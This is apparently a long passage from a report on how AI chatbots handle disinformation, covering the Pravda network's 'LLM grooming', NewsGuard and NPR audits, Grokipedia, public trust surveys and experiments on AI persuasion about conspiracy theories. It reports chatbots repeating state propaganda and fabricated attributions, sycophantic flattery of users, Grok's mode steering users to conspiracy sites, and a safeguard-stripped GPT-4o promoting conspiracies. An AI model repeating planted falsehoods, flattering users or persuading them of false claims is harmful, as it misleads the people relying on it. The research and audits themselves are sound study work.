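Web search has made assistants more useful but also more likely to repeat false claims. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites and audits chatbots, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The Decoder reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year, as they gained web search. So the share of responses that rejected the false claim must also have risen, from about 51% to 65%.

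### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of nearly 300 websites that look like news outlets and carry pro-Russian material for readers in more than 80 countries. It started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference, identified the network in 2024 and found that TigerWeb, a company in Crimea, had helped set it up (The Daily Declaration, 2025). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

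NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that in a further test that May, chatbots failed to counter such claims 24% of the time, a figure that includes non-responses.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question to allow for chance. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting as disinformation some answers that had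 flagged a claim.

All 34 links appeared in answers to questions about narrow claims that other outlets had hardly covered, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. None appeared in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were running into data voids and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

The two explanations are compatible, as Riddle also argues. If a propagandist invents an event, nobody else will have written about it, so the invention creates a void. A network that publishes millions of articles can create such voids constantly. The experiment with one page per void suggests that this volume is often unnecessary. Copies could still matter when a search returns several of them, since repetition swayed models in the laboratory. Alyukov's study is also small, and it collected all its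 answers on one day.

A later study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, examined 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of the answers, but only two links to sites in the Pravda network. Other governments use similar methods. NewsGuard found Microsoft's Copilot citing AmigoNews for a false story about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. Viginum says Chinese state media employees run AmigoNews and 12 other fake news sites.

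### State media in training text

None of these tests can show how propaganda affects a model during training. A more direct study in Nature by Waight and colleagues, which *InfoOps Bench* (2026) summarises, found that models rate governments more favourably when people ask in the national language of a country with tight media control. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million state media articles, suggests a likely reason. Outlets whose content the state controls are over-represented in web text in languages such as Belarusian and Uyghur, and their prevalence in English web text has risen sharply over the past decade relative to that of editorially independent state media.

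Preferring official sources would not protect users here, because it would favor a government's own outlets. One remedy is to filter the training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a multilingual model removed sites known for disinformation and filtered Russian-language text on some topics. The developers argue that Russian law suppresses contrary views, so the apparent agreement in that text does not come from people reaching the same conclusion. This is a sound reason to discount the agreement, but filtering by topic can also remove accurate reporting by Russians who defied the law, without users knowing it is missing. The developers also cite NewsGuard's one-third figure to support the filtering, so a disputed statistic has already helped shape a model's training data.

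### The NPR and NewsGuard test

In August 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, published a test of AI chatbots that it had run with NewsGuard. The 30 questions were based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. For example, after Russia shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, and NPR asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. All of them caught the false premise, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

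Across all the questions, the six chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. Four search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure only if all its relevant links gave false information, so a page with several false links and one accurate one would pass. The chatbots failed less often even though the standard was easier for search engines to meet.

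The 62 AI summaries that appeared above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, though most still debunked the story. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and were mostly wrong. Google objected that many of the answers NPR had marked as failures still gave useful context, and that the questions were rare. A test built from known propaganda can't measure how often people meet such errors in ordinary use, but the difference between Google's and Bing's summaries suggests that the failures are not inevitable.

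The results probably also depended on whether anyone had already published a rebuttal. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which newspapers also cover, so the fact-checks may explain only part of the gap.

### NewsGuard's audit of Claude

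NewsGuard had reported a worse result for Claude that spring. In late April 2026, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, tested the free version of Claude on ten false claims from Russian sources and ten from pro-Iranian ones. They asked about each claim in three ways: a neutral "innocent" question, a "leading" question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" request for help spreading it. The table shows how often Claude gave false information.

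| Type of prompt | Pro-Russian claims | Pro-Iranian claims |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent or leading | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Malign | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Claude gave false answers to three of 20 innocent or leading questions about Russian claims, and it cited Russian state-affiliated media in all three, a citation rate of 15%. In seven earlier audits between March 2025 and February 2026, it cited such media only 4% of the time on similar questions. It also repeated the fewest false claims of the ten chatbots in each of those audits.

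The increase may be real, but the sample is very small. If the true rate were still 4%, three or more such answers out of 20 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The 20 questions included two about each claim, so the answers were not independent, which makes a chance result more likely than that 4% suggests. Even if the answers were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

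Claude told a user that the French magazine Le Point had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had deserted. Le Point had not reported this. The story came from a fake video with the magazine's logo. Claude cited a Pravda site and apparently never searched Le Point's own. In the NPR test four months later, Meta AI also attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine. These forgers were exploiting people's trust in a mainstream source, so an assistant needed to check whether Le Point had published the story, and telling it to trust the magazine more would not have helped.

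Marchl and colleagues also quote Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a group that audits algorithms. He thinks news coverage of the Pravda network may have raised its sites in search rankings. Search engines often count a link as a sign of a site's importance, even if the article containing the link calls the site propaganda.

NewsGuard sent Anthropic questions on Thursday, 30 April. Anthropic asked about the method on Friday, and NewsGuard supplied it. By Monday, when NewsGuard published the audit, Anthropic had not answered the questions or two further emails.

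### NewsGuard's interests and its critics

NewsGuard sells its ratings and its database of false claims to technology companies, so it benefits if AI companies worry about false claims. In its May 2025 report, it offered the named results to employees of those companies. It still published results that made chatbots look good, including Claude's earlier first places and the NPR test. The bigger problem is that its database is proprietary, so outsiders cannot draw their own sample to check whether the claims in an audit are typical.

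Many American conservatives regard NewsGuard as politically biased. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has published comparisons in which NewsGuard gives left-leaning outlets much higher average scores than right-leaning ones. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who soon after became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel" that cut off advertising to disfavoured outlets. Critics also point to a Pentagon contract worth about $750,000 for access to NewsGuard's database. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same nine criteria to every site and that some conservative outlets outscore liberal ones.

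Average scores alone cannot show whether the ratings are biased or the outlets differ in accuracy. The complaint matters most when an assistant uses the ratings to choose between American news outlets. It matters much less for the Le Point story, because a reader can check the magazine's website without relying on NewsGuard's judgment.

NewsGuard's headline figures also need careful reading because they count refusals as failures to debunk. Lin and Blachez (August 2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves the user uninformed but doesn't repeat the false claim.

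### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by its model Grok, in October 2025, a few months after it had twice had to repair Grok's prompt. In January 2026 the Guardian put more than a dozen questions to ChatGPT, which cited Grokipedia nine times. The subjects included Iran's paramilitary forces and the British historian Richard Evans, about whom ChatGPT repeated claims that the newspaper had already debunked. It did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked about better-known subjects of misinformation, such as the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The Guardian also reported that Claude had cited the encyclopaedia. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT's search aims to draw on a broad range of sources and viewpoints.

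A larger count suggests that Grokipedia's share was still small. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, told The Verge that Grokipedia appeared in about 263,000 of ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts, or 2%. English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or 21%.

Elon Musk presents Grokipedia as a corrective to what he sees as Wikipedia's left-wing bias. An assistant should not exclude it because of its owner, but it should not treat it as independent confirmation either. Many Grokipedia entries adapt Wikipedia's text, so agreement between the two often adds no evidence. Where they differ, the assistant can check the sources Grokipedia cites. If the assistant cites only the entry, it is relying on another language model's interpretation of sources it has not examined itself.

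### Leading questions and agreement with the user

The way users phrase a question can also steer an assistant towards weak sources. In Maristany de las Casas' test, Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions. The share rose to 18% when the question contained an assumption, such as "Why did NATO start the war in Ukraine?", and to 24% when it demanded material to support a fixed opinion. These are counts of citations, not of false statements. Someone who asks for examples of Ukrainian recruiters seizing men in the street will naturally get more Russian sources, and some of the examples may be true.

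Training a model on people's judgments of answers may teach it to agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people comparing two answers tended to prefer the one that matched the user's stated views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

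In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this tendency, even in chatbots' answers about conspiracy theories. In late 2024 they played a "casually curious" user who asked seven chatbots about nine theories. Five were old: chemtrails, the Kennedy assassination, 9/11 as an inside job, Barack Obama's supposed birth in Kenya and the "Great Replacement" of white people. Four concerned recent news, including Hurricane Milton and the attempt to kill Donald Trump. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones.

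That comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of the "neutral" questions were loaded. The study's *Supplementary Materials for "Just Asking Questions"* list "Why was Hurricane Milton geoengineered?" as neutral. The researchers also asked each question once, with no follow-up, whereas a determined believer might press the chatbot further. Guerra's team likewise found no large effect when they made the user's tone sceptical, excited or neutral, but a change of tone is milder than a false premise.

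The safeguards varied by theory and by chatbot. The chatbots usually countered claims about 9/11, Obama, chemtrails and the hurricane with facts and pointed users to reliable sources. They more often expressed open disapproval of racist theories, but gave fewer sources. The safeguards were weakest on the Kennedy assassination, where most chatbots listed several possibilities without choosing one, and were also weaker than usual on the claims about Trump. Perplexity was the most consistent at giving facts and sources. Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 of the 88 questions. Grok's "Fun Mode", which xAI removed that December, joked about the theories and directed users to websites that promote them.

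FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies built their safeguards selectively, focusing mostly on racism and national trauma. But they could not see the safeguards, and another explanation is possible. Old political theories have many published rebuttals, which a model would learn from even without special training. The chatbots are also two years old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's assistants would answer.

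### Health questions designed to mislead

Nicholas Tiller's audit of health answers, published in BMJ Open in April 2026, is also easy to misread. It rated 49.6% of answers problematic, which HealthDay (2026) breaks down into 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly problematic.

The researchers wrote 50 questions to push the five chatbots, all from February 2025, towards misinformation or bad advice. According to BMJ Group, the researchers warned that this may have overstated the problem. The 49.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often patients get bad answers, especially not in late 2026.

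Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If a user asks which alternative treatments work for a disease, a chatbot may fill out the list with treatments that don't. The chatbots also sounded confident throughout and declined only two of the 250 questions. None gave a fully accurate list of references, so a sceptical user who tried to check the answers would often have failed.

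### Who decides that a claim is false

Each of these audits relies on a list of false claims or correct answers, and a sceptic can object that the lists come from the institutions in dispute. The BMJ Open audit used the scientific consensus as its standard for questions with fixed answers, but the consensus was wrong about ulcers in the 1980s. FitzGerald and colleagues define verified sources broadly as government sources, official inquiries, peer-reviewed articles and well-respected news outlets, and they include the Kennedy theories among those "comprehensively debunked".

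The objection is a good one in the case of Kennedy's assassination. In 1979 a US House of Representatives committee concluded that he was probably killed as a result of a conspiracy. This official finding is weak because it relied heavily on a sound recording that a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected in 1982. But a chatbot that mentioned it beside the Warren Commission's earlier finding that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone could have lost marks for presenting both sides as equal. FitzGerald and colleagues themselves say that many questions about the assassination remain open.

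Most items on the lists are much easier to settle. Two Honolulu newspapers announced Obama's birth in August 1961, when nobody had a reason to fake evidence of it. Claude told NewsGuard's testers that China announced new oil deals in yuan in April 2026, a claim that can also be checked against the public record.

Some claims have one part that is easy to check and another that is harder. Claude repeated a story that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians dying each month while crossing the river Tisza to avoid the draft. Anyone can check what Human Rights Watch published. Marchl and colleagues take the number of deaths from Ukrainian officials, who reported 70 on all the country's borders since February 2022. Ukraine has a motive to understate the figure, so a sceptic need not accept it. But 450 deaths a month would be 5,400 a year, and police in Romania and Hungary, which the Tisza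 also runs through, would be finding bodies too.

Auditors could answer much of the objection by publishing the record that settles each item and leaving out claims that rest only on an agency's word. They should also include true claims that officials once denied. An assistant can now get a perfect score on NewsGuard's tests by rejecting everything that no official source has confirmed. In 2009, an assistant following that rule would have rejected the branch managers' complaints about Horizon.

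## Who trusts which sources

The group of sceptics who would reject an auditor's list of false claims changes over time. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans largely swapped levels of trust in the federal government between 2024 and 2025, and trust in its health agencies shifted too. Some distrust is much older than these shifts, and some of it is deserved.

### The American press, government and scientists

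Gallup asks Americans how much they trust the mass media, "such as newspapers, TV and radio", to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. In September 2026, a third answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" (Saad, 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*). In Gallup's polls from the 1970s, between 68% and 72% gave one of those answers.

Between 2025 and 2026, trust in the media rose from 8% to 22% among Republicans and barely changed among Democrats, going from 51% to 50% (Axios, *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum*, 2025; Fischer, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, 2026). The 2025 poll reached 1,000 adults by telephone and had a margin of error of 4 points, according to Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low*. If the 2026 sample was about the same size, the overall rise from 28% to 33% could be due to chance, but the rise among Republicans is too large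 for that. Trump was president during both polls, so a change of president doesn't explain the Republican rise.

Trust in government follows the party in power more closely. The Pew Research Center asks how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. In May 2024, under President Biden, 33% of liberal Democrats and 7% of conservative Republicans said "just about always" or "most of the time". By September 2025, under President Trump, the figures were 5% and 26%, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology*. All four figures are far below the 73% of all Americans who gave those answers in 1958, in the series Pew Research Center (2025) compiled.

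Americans trust scientists much more than the press. *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's interest, though fewer do than before the pandemic. In October 2024, Pew found that 88% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, as did 66% of Republicans, very few of whom trusted the press at the time.

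*Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that Americans' average confidence in their national institutions has been below 30% for five years in a row. The average doesn't show how a person's trust varies between sources, which matters to an assistant because someone who dismisses a newspaper's report of a study might accept the study itself.

### Health agencies before and after January 2025

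The share of Republicans who trusted the CDC to provide reliable information fell from 90% in March 2020 to 40% in September 2023, according to KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025). Democrats' trust stayed high throughout Biden's presidency and fell after Trump returned to office.

Three sets of polls follow the change. KFF asked 1,426 adults in January 2026 whether they trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. WYDaily (2025) reported on a similar KFF question about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asked soon after the change of administration. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) asked 2,205 adults in March 2026 whether they trusted the CDC's health recommendations.

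| Question | Dates | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, vaccine information (WYDaily) | September 2023 to spring 2025 | 86% to 67% | 42% to 52% |
| CDC, vaccine information (KFF) | September 2023 to January 2026 | 88% to 55% | 40% to 43% |
| CDC, health recommendations (Harvard) | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |

Democrats lost far more trust than Republicans gained. The changes in Republicans' trust in the CDC are small enough to be sampling error, so the new leadership has done little to win back the people who stopped trusting the agency during the pandemic.

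Some of the Democratic decline looks like a reaction to who was in charge. Trust in the FDA had already dropped 19 points by the spring of 2025, before the agencies had made most of their controversial decisions. But party loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because Harvard also found a fall among independents, from 77% to 47%. The CDC itself had changed. It had rewritten its page on vaccines and autism, and in January 2026 it announced a childhood schedule that, with changes made the previous autumn, cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11. Kennedy, the health secretary, predicted that the new schedule would rebuild trust. KFF found that among people who had heard about it, 53% trusted the health agencies less as a result and 14% trusted them more. Even among supporters of Kennedy's movement, 28% trusted them more and 27% trusted them less.

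Recent polls give opposite answers on which party trusts the CDC more. In July 2026, KFF reported that 58% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans trusted it for reliable health information. Harvard's poll found trust among 34% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans. Overall public trust was almost the same in both, at 51% in KFF's poll and 50% in Harvard's. Differences in question wording may explain the partisan reversal. A Democrat could believe that the CDC's staff still publish sound information about the flu but reject recommendations that Kennedy's appointees wrote.

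Democrats and Republicans differ less on whether the agencies are independent. In KFF's January poll, 41% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans were confident that federal health agencies act without outside interference. In its April poll, fewer than half of the public had that confidence in the CDC, the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency.

In KFF's July survey, 86% of people said they trusted their own doctor, including large majorities in both parties. Rozansky (2026), in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*, reports that in surveys from April 2021 to August 2026, confidence in health institutions declined during Trump's second term while confidence in people's own providers stayed high. An assistant can't gain the same trust simply by citing a medical association, because people were rating someone they had met.

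### Black Americans and the Tuskegee study

Many people have blamed Black Americans' distrust of medicine on the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left syphilis untreated in Black men in Alabama. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker tried to measure the study's effect in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018).

They could not just compare Black men's health before and after the study became public in 1972, because many other things changed in those years. Instead they compared older Black men with other groups, and checked whether the gap grew more in places closer to Tuskegee, where men were more likely to identify with the victims. In simplified form, with each change measured from before 1972 to after it:

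effect = (change for Black men − change for other groups, near Tuskegee) − (the same difference, far from Tuskegee)

After the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study, older Black men who lived nearer to Tuskegee saw doctors less and died at higher rates. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, about 35% of the 1980 life expectancy gap between Black and white men.

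That is a surprisingly large effect for one news story. The estimate assumes that nothing else in the 1970s harmed older Black men near Tuskegee but spared the comparison groups, which is hard to test. The method would count any such harm, perhaps from the loss of a hospital that mainly served Black patients, as an effect of the disclosure.

Survey evidence also challenges the usual explanation that Black Americans distrust medicine because of the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 2005 Dwayne Brandon, Lydia Isaac and Thomas LaVeist published a telephone survey of 277 Black and 101 white adults in Baltimore. Black respondents trusted medical care less, but they were no more likely than white respondents to know about Tuskegee, and knowing about it did not predict distrust. Simar Bajaj and Fatima Cody Stanford argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021 that the focus on Tuskegee distracts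 from the racism Black patients face in everyday care.

These findings conflict with Alsan and Wanamaker less than they may seem to. Middle-aged men in Alabama in 1973 could have stayed away from doctors because of the news about Tuskegee, while people in Baltimore three decades later distrusted doctors because of their own appointments. But if Bajaj and Stanford are right, an assistant that responds to a Black patient's doubts by acknowledging Tuskegee may be addressing the wrong grievance.

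The recent fall in Black Americans' trust in the CDC probably has little to do with the Tuskegee syphilis study. In Harvard's poll, 77% of Black adults trusted the agency's recommendations in the spring of 2025, the same share as the general public. A year later 43% did, compared with 50% of the public. The study was no better known in 2026 than in 2025. Most Black voters are Democrats, so they were probably reacting largely to the same events as other Democrats.

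### High trust in countries with a controlled press

The public relations firm Edelman (2026) interviewed nearly 34,000 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025. Its index averages the percentages of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. China and the United Arab Emirates scored highest, at 80. The United States scored 47, Britain 44 and Japan 38.

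The index averages trust in four institutions, so it is only a rough guide to trust in the media. But even if 90% of people in China trusted each of the other three, 50% would have to trust the media for the average to reach 80.

Chinese respondents have reasons to exaggerate their support for the regime. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg tested whether they do in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), using list experiments. Some respondents see several harmless statements, and others see the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of the sensitive statement. If the average is 2.0 for the short list and 2.6 for the long one, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. Direct questions showed support for the regime about 25 percentage points higher than the list experiments did.

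Taking 25 points off China's score would leave 55, still above the American figure. This correction is crude, because the index also covers businesses and charities, which people can criticise more safely, but it suggests that much of the reported trust is sincere. Edelman did not collect data in China or Thailand on whether people consider their institutions ethical and competent, so its survey can't show what that trust is based on. Edelman also has a commercial interest in these results, since the Guardian reported in 2023 that the firm had worked for the Saudi and Emirati governments.

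Government control of the press doesn't always produce trust. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 *Digital News Report*, 40% of people surveyed across 48 markets said they could trust most news most of the time. The figure was 67% in Finland but only 22% in Hungary, where allies of the government had bought up much of the press. Unlike people in China, Hungarians could still read independent outlets that explained who owned the others. If that is why they were sceptical, their low trust was a sign that they were well informed.

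An assistant that judged reliability by trust surveys would give Chinese state media more weight than British newspapers, even though Chinese outlets can lose their licences for contradicting the government.

### Trust in AI assistants

In Edelman's survey from a year earlier, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a 17-country study by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland, found that the strongest predictor of whether a person trusted AI was confidence that laws and other safeguards make it safe. Someone who thinks regulators serve the industries they oversee is therefore likely to distrust AI as well, and may not see it as a neutral alternative to the institutions they reject.

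Americans' attitudes to AI divide much less by party than their attitudes to the press. About half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. That question measures worry about AI in general, though, and someone who worries about job losses may still trust an assistant's answer about a rash.

KFF (2026) found that few adults trust AI tools for health information, but that most of those who have used them for this purpose do. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, only about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health advice. The difference may come from the wording, because someone can find a tool reliable enough to consult without vouching for its accuracy. Neither poll shows that using AI builds trust in it, since people who already trust a tool are more likely to try it.

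Young adults use AI for health information more than older people do. According to KFF, 28% of those aged 18 to 29 had used it for mental health advice in the past year, compared with about one in six adults overall.

There is little evidence that people turn to AI assistants because they distrust the press. The Reuters Institute's findings on heavier chatbot use at the political extremes, and on source-checking in Hungary and Romania, fit the idea. But the first may reflect a greater interest in news, and the second compares countries that differ in many other ways. The evidence on health is slightly more direct. Roughly two in ten people in the poll that PBS described said one reason they used AI was that a provider had ignored or dismissed them in the past. They were unhappy with their own treatment, but that doesn't mean they distrusted the CDC.

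### AI use and belief in vaccine myths

In May 2026, KFF surveyed 2,480 adults about vaccines and their use of AI for health advice. Among those who used AI for this at least weekly, 35% said it was "definitely" or "probably" true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never did. KFF found a similar pattern for the claim that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA. The results, published in June, seemed to show that AI was misleading people about vaccines.

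Frequent AI users were still more likely than non-users to believe the myths after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and party. This rules out some simple explanations, such as AI users being younger, but it does not show that AI changed anyone's mind.

Belief could come before chatbot use. A parent who has heard the claim that vaccines cause autism has more reason to ask a chatbot about it than a parent who has never worried. Two thirds of adults told KFF that they had heard the claim, so there are many such parents. KFF interviewed each person only once, so it can't tell whether the belief or the chatbot use came first.

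Lacking a trusted health provider could also lead people both to use chatbots and to believe the autism claim. KFF's *Poll* (2026) reports that 39% of people without a provider they trust believed the claim, compared with 24% of people who have one. People without a trusted doctor also have more need of a chatbot. KFF controlled for insurance in some comparisons, but a person can have insurance and still distrust every doctor they have seen.

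Social media is another possible cause. The gap there was larger, with 37% of weekly users of social media for health believing the claim, compared with 16% of people who never use it that way. If many weekly AI users are also weekly social media users, they could have picked up the myth on Facebook or TikTok. But this overlap probably explains only part of the gap. If belief depended entirely on social media, and everyone used it for health either weekly or never, about nine in ten weekly AI users would have to be weekly social media users to reach their 35% rate of belief, which seems too many.

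AI may contribute. A worried parent, for example, might ask leading questions and get answers that focus mostly on rare harms. But some evidence suggests that chatbots don't simply tell people that vaccines cause autism. Vaccines were among the chatbots' best subjects in Nicholas Tiller's tests, and ChatGPT rejected the autism claim when researchers asked about it in October 2026. To find out whether assistants change beliefs, researchers need to randomly assign people to use them.

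Most people who believed a myth were unsure about it. Fewer than one in ten adults called any of the four vaccine myths in the poll "definitely true", while at least half chose "probably true" or "probably false" for each. KFF put 31% of adults in a "mixed middle" that gave both true and false answers to the four claims, often without certainty. This group included 44% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats. The mixed middle is a much larger audience for a well-reasoned answer than the 1% of adults who consistently believed all four myths.

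### Limits of trust surveys

People often use sources they say they distrust. KFF describes a research letter in JAMA, based on a 2024 national survey, in which 78% of social media users thought health information there was false or misleading, yet 21.6% of users had made at least one health decision because of something they saw there. If the same is true of AI, low stated trust won't protect people from bad answers. Confidence in their own judgment may not protect them either. In KFF's May survey, 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false in AI health advice, but KFF did not test whether they could.

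Small differences in wording also change the results a lot. Harvard found that 66% of adults trusted their state health department, while KFF found that 38% trusted their state government officials for health information. Many people presumably thought of doctors and nurses when they answered Harvard's question, and of the governor when they answered KFF's.

"The media" is especially vague. Gallup asks about newspapers, television and radio but names no outlet, so one person may think of CNN and another of a local station. When Pew asked about particular outlets in March 2025, more than half of Republicans said they trusted Fox News. Six months later, 8% of Republicans told Gallup that they trusted the mass media, which includes Fox News by any ordinary definition. Many Republicans evidently took Gallup's question to be about the outlets they dislike. An assistant would misjudge them if it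 read the 8% as a rejection of all journalism.

People who distrust the press may still value its criticism of politicians. *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 80% of Americans hold the view in its title, up from 75% a year earlier. By Gallup's measure, about 67% lack trust in the media. Even if the other 20% all distrust the media, at least 47% of Americans both distrust it and value its criticism of politicians. These people might welcome an assistant that passes on an investigative report along with its documents, but object to one that asks them to believe the report because a famous newspaper printed it.

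Low trust is sometimes justified. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, so a higher average is an improvement only if the institutions deserve it. Surveys can't separate justified from unjustified distrust because they measure how much people trust an agency, not what they know about it. A Flint resident who distrusted the state's environmental agency in July 2015 and a parent who distrusts every study of the MMR vaccine would both report low trust to a pollster, though only the Flint resident had good grounds for it.

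## Whether sceptical people accept an assistant's answer

KFF's survey could not show whether chatbots change what people believe about vaccines, but researchers have run experiments that can test such effects. Most of these experiments measure whether people believe a particular claim afterwards. Believing a claim, trusting the assistant and thinking that it weighs sources by fair rules are three different things. For example, a father who distrusts the CDC might read an assistant's account of the Danish vaccine study and conclude that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. He could still doubt the assistant's next answer and suspect that the company behind it had tuned it to side with officials.

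### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The treatment group then spent about eight minutes messaging GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to rebut their evidence. A control group talked to the same model about something else. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

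Belief fell by 21% in the first experiment and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. In the first experiment, belief had not significantly recovered after ten days or after two months. About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, down from 16.8.

People with little trust in institutions or in AI changed their minds less than others. But every group the researchers compared moved, with estimated falls ranging from about 7 to 21 points. The typical estimate for people with minimal trust in AI was about 10 points.

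These effects are large for such a short conversation, but most people still believed the theory after their belief fell by a fifth. The participants were also people who take paid online surveys for researchers. People who think universities are part of a conspiracy are unlikely to sign up, so the most distrustful were probably missing.

### Facts and rapport

The chatbot may have succeeded because it was patient and polite, or because people assumed a machine had no agenda. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested explanations like these by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

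| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 points |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only removing facts and reasoning made a clear difference. The informing version was much less warm than the original but worked about as well. It is also the closest to how people normally use an assistant, so its result is the most relevant here. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so rapport might still help a little.

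In a second experiment, with the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and 11.8 points after a single tailored message, so much of the reduction doesn't require a long exchange.

In one conversation, the AI explained that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge, which made it look as if it were flying. A sceptic can look at the photographs and see that this makes sense. In another, it gave a figure from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, for the temperature of burning steel. Someone who thinks the government planned 9/11 has no reason to accept that figure on the agency's word. The researchers counted both as specific factual claims, so their results don't show which kind works better on people who distrust the government.

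In the study, belief fell further in conversations where the AI cited more sources and expert opinion, even after adjusting for how much other evidence it gave. This was a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned the number of citations. The AI may have cited more sources on subjects where the evidence was better.

Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and others, in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as those who knew it was an AI. Across three experiments, each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the effect. People whose trust was well below average still moved by 10.7 points. An assistant can therefore persuade people who do not trust it much, provided it gives them evidence.

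### False claims can be as persuasive

Evidence is persuasive even when the AI has made it up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
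|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
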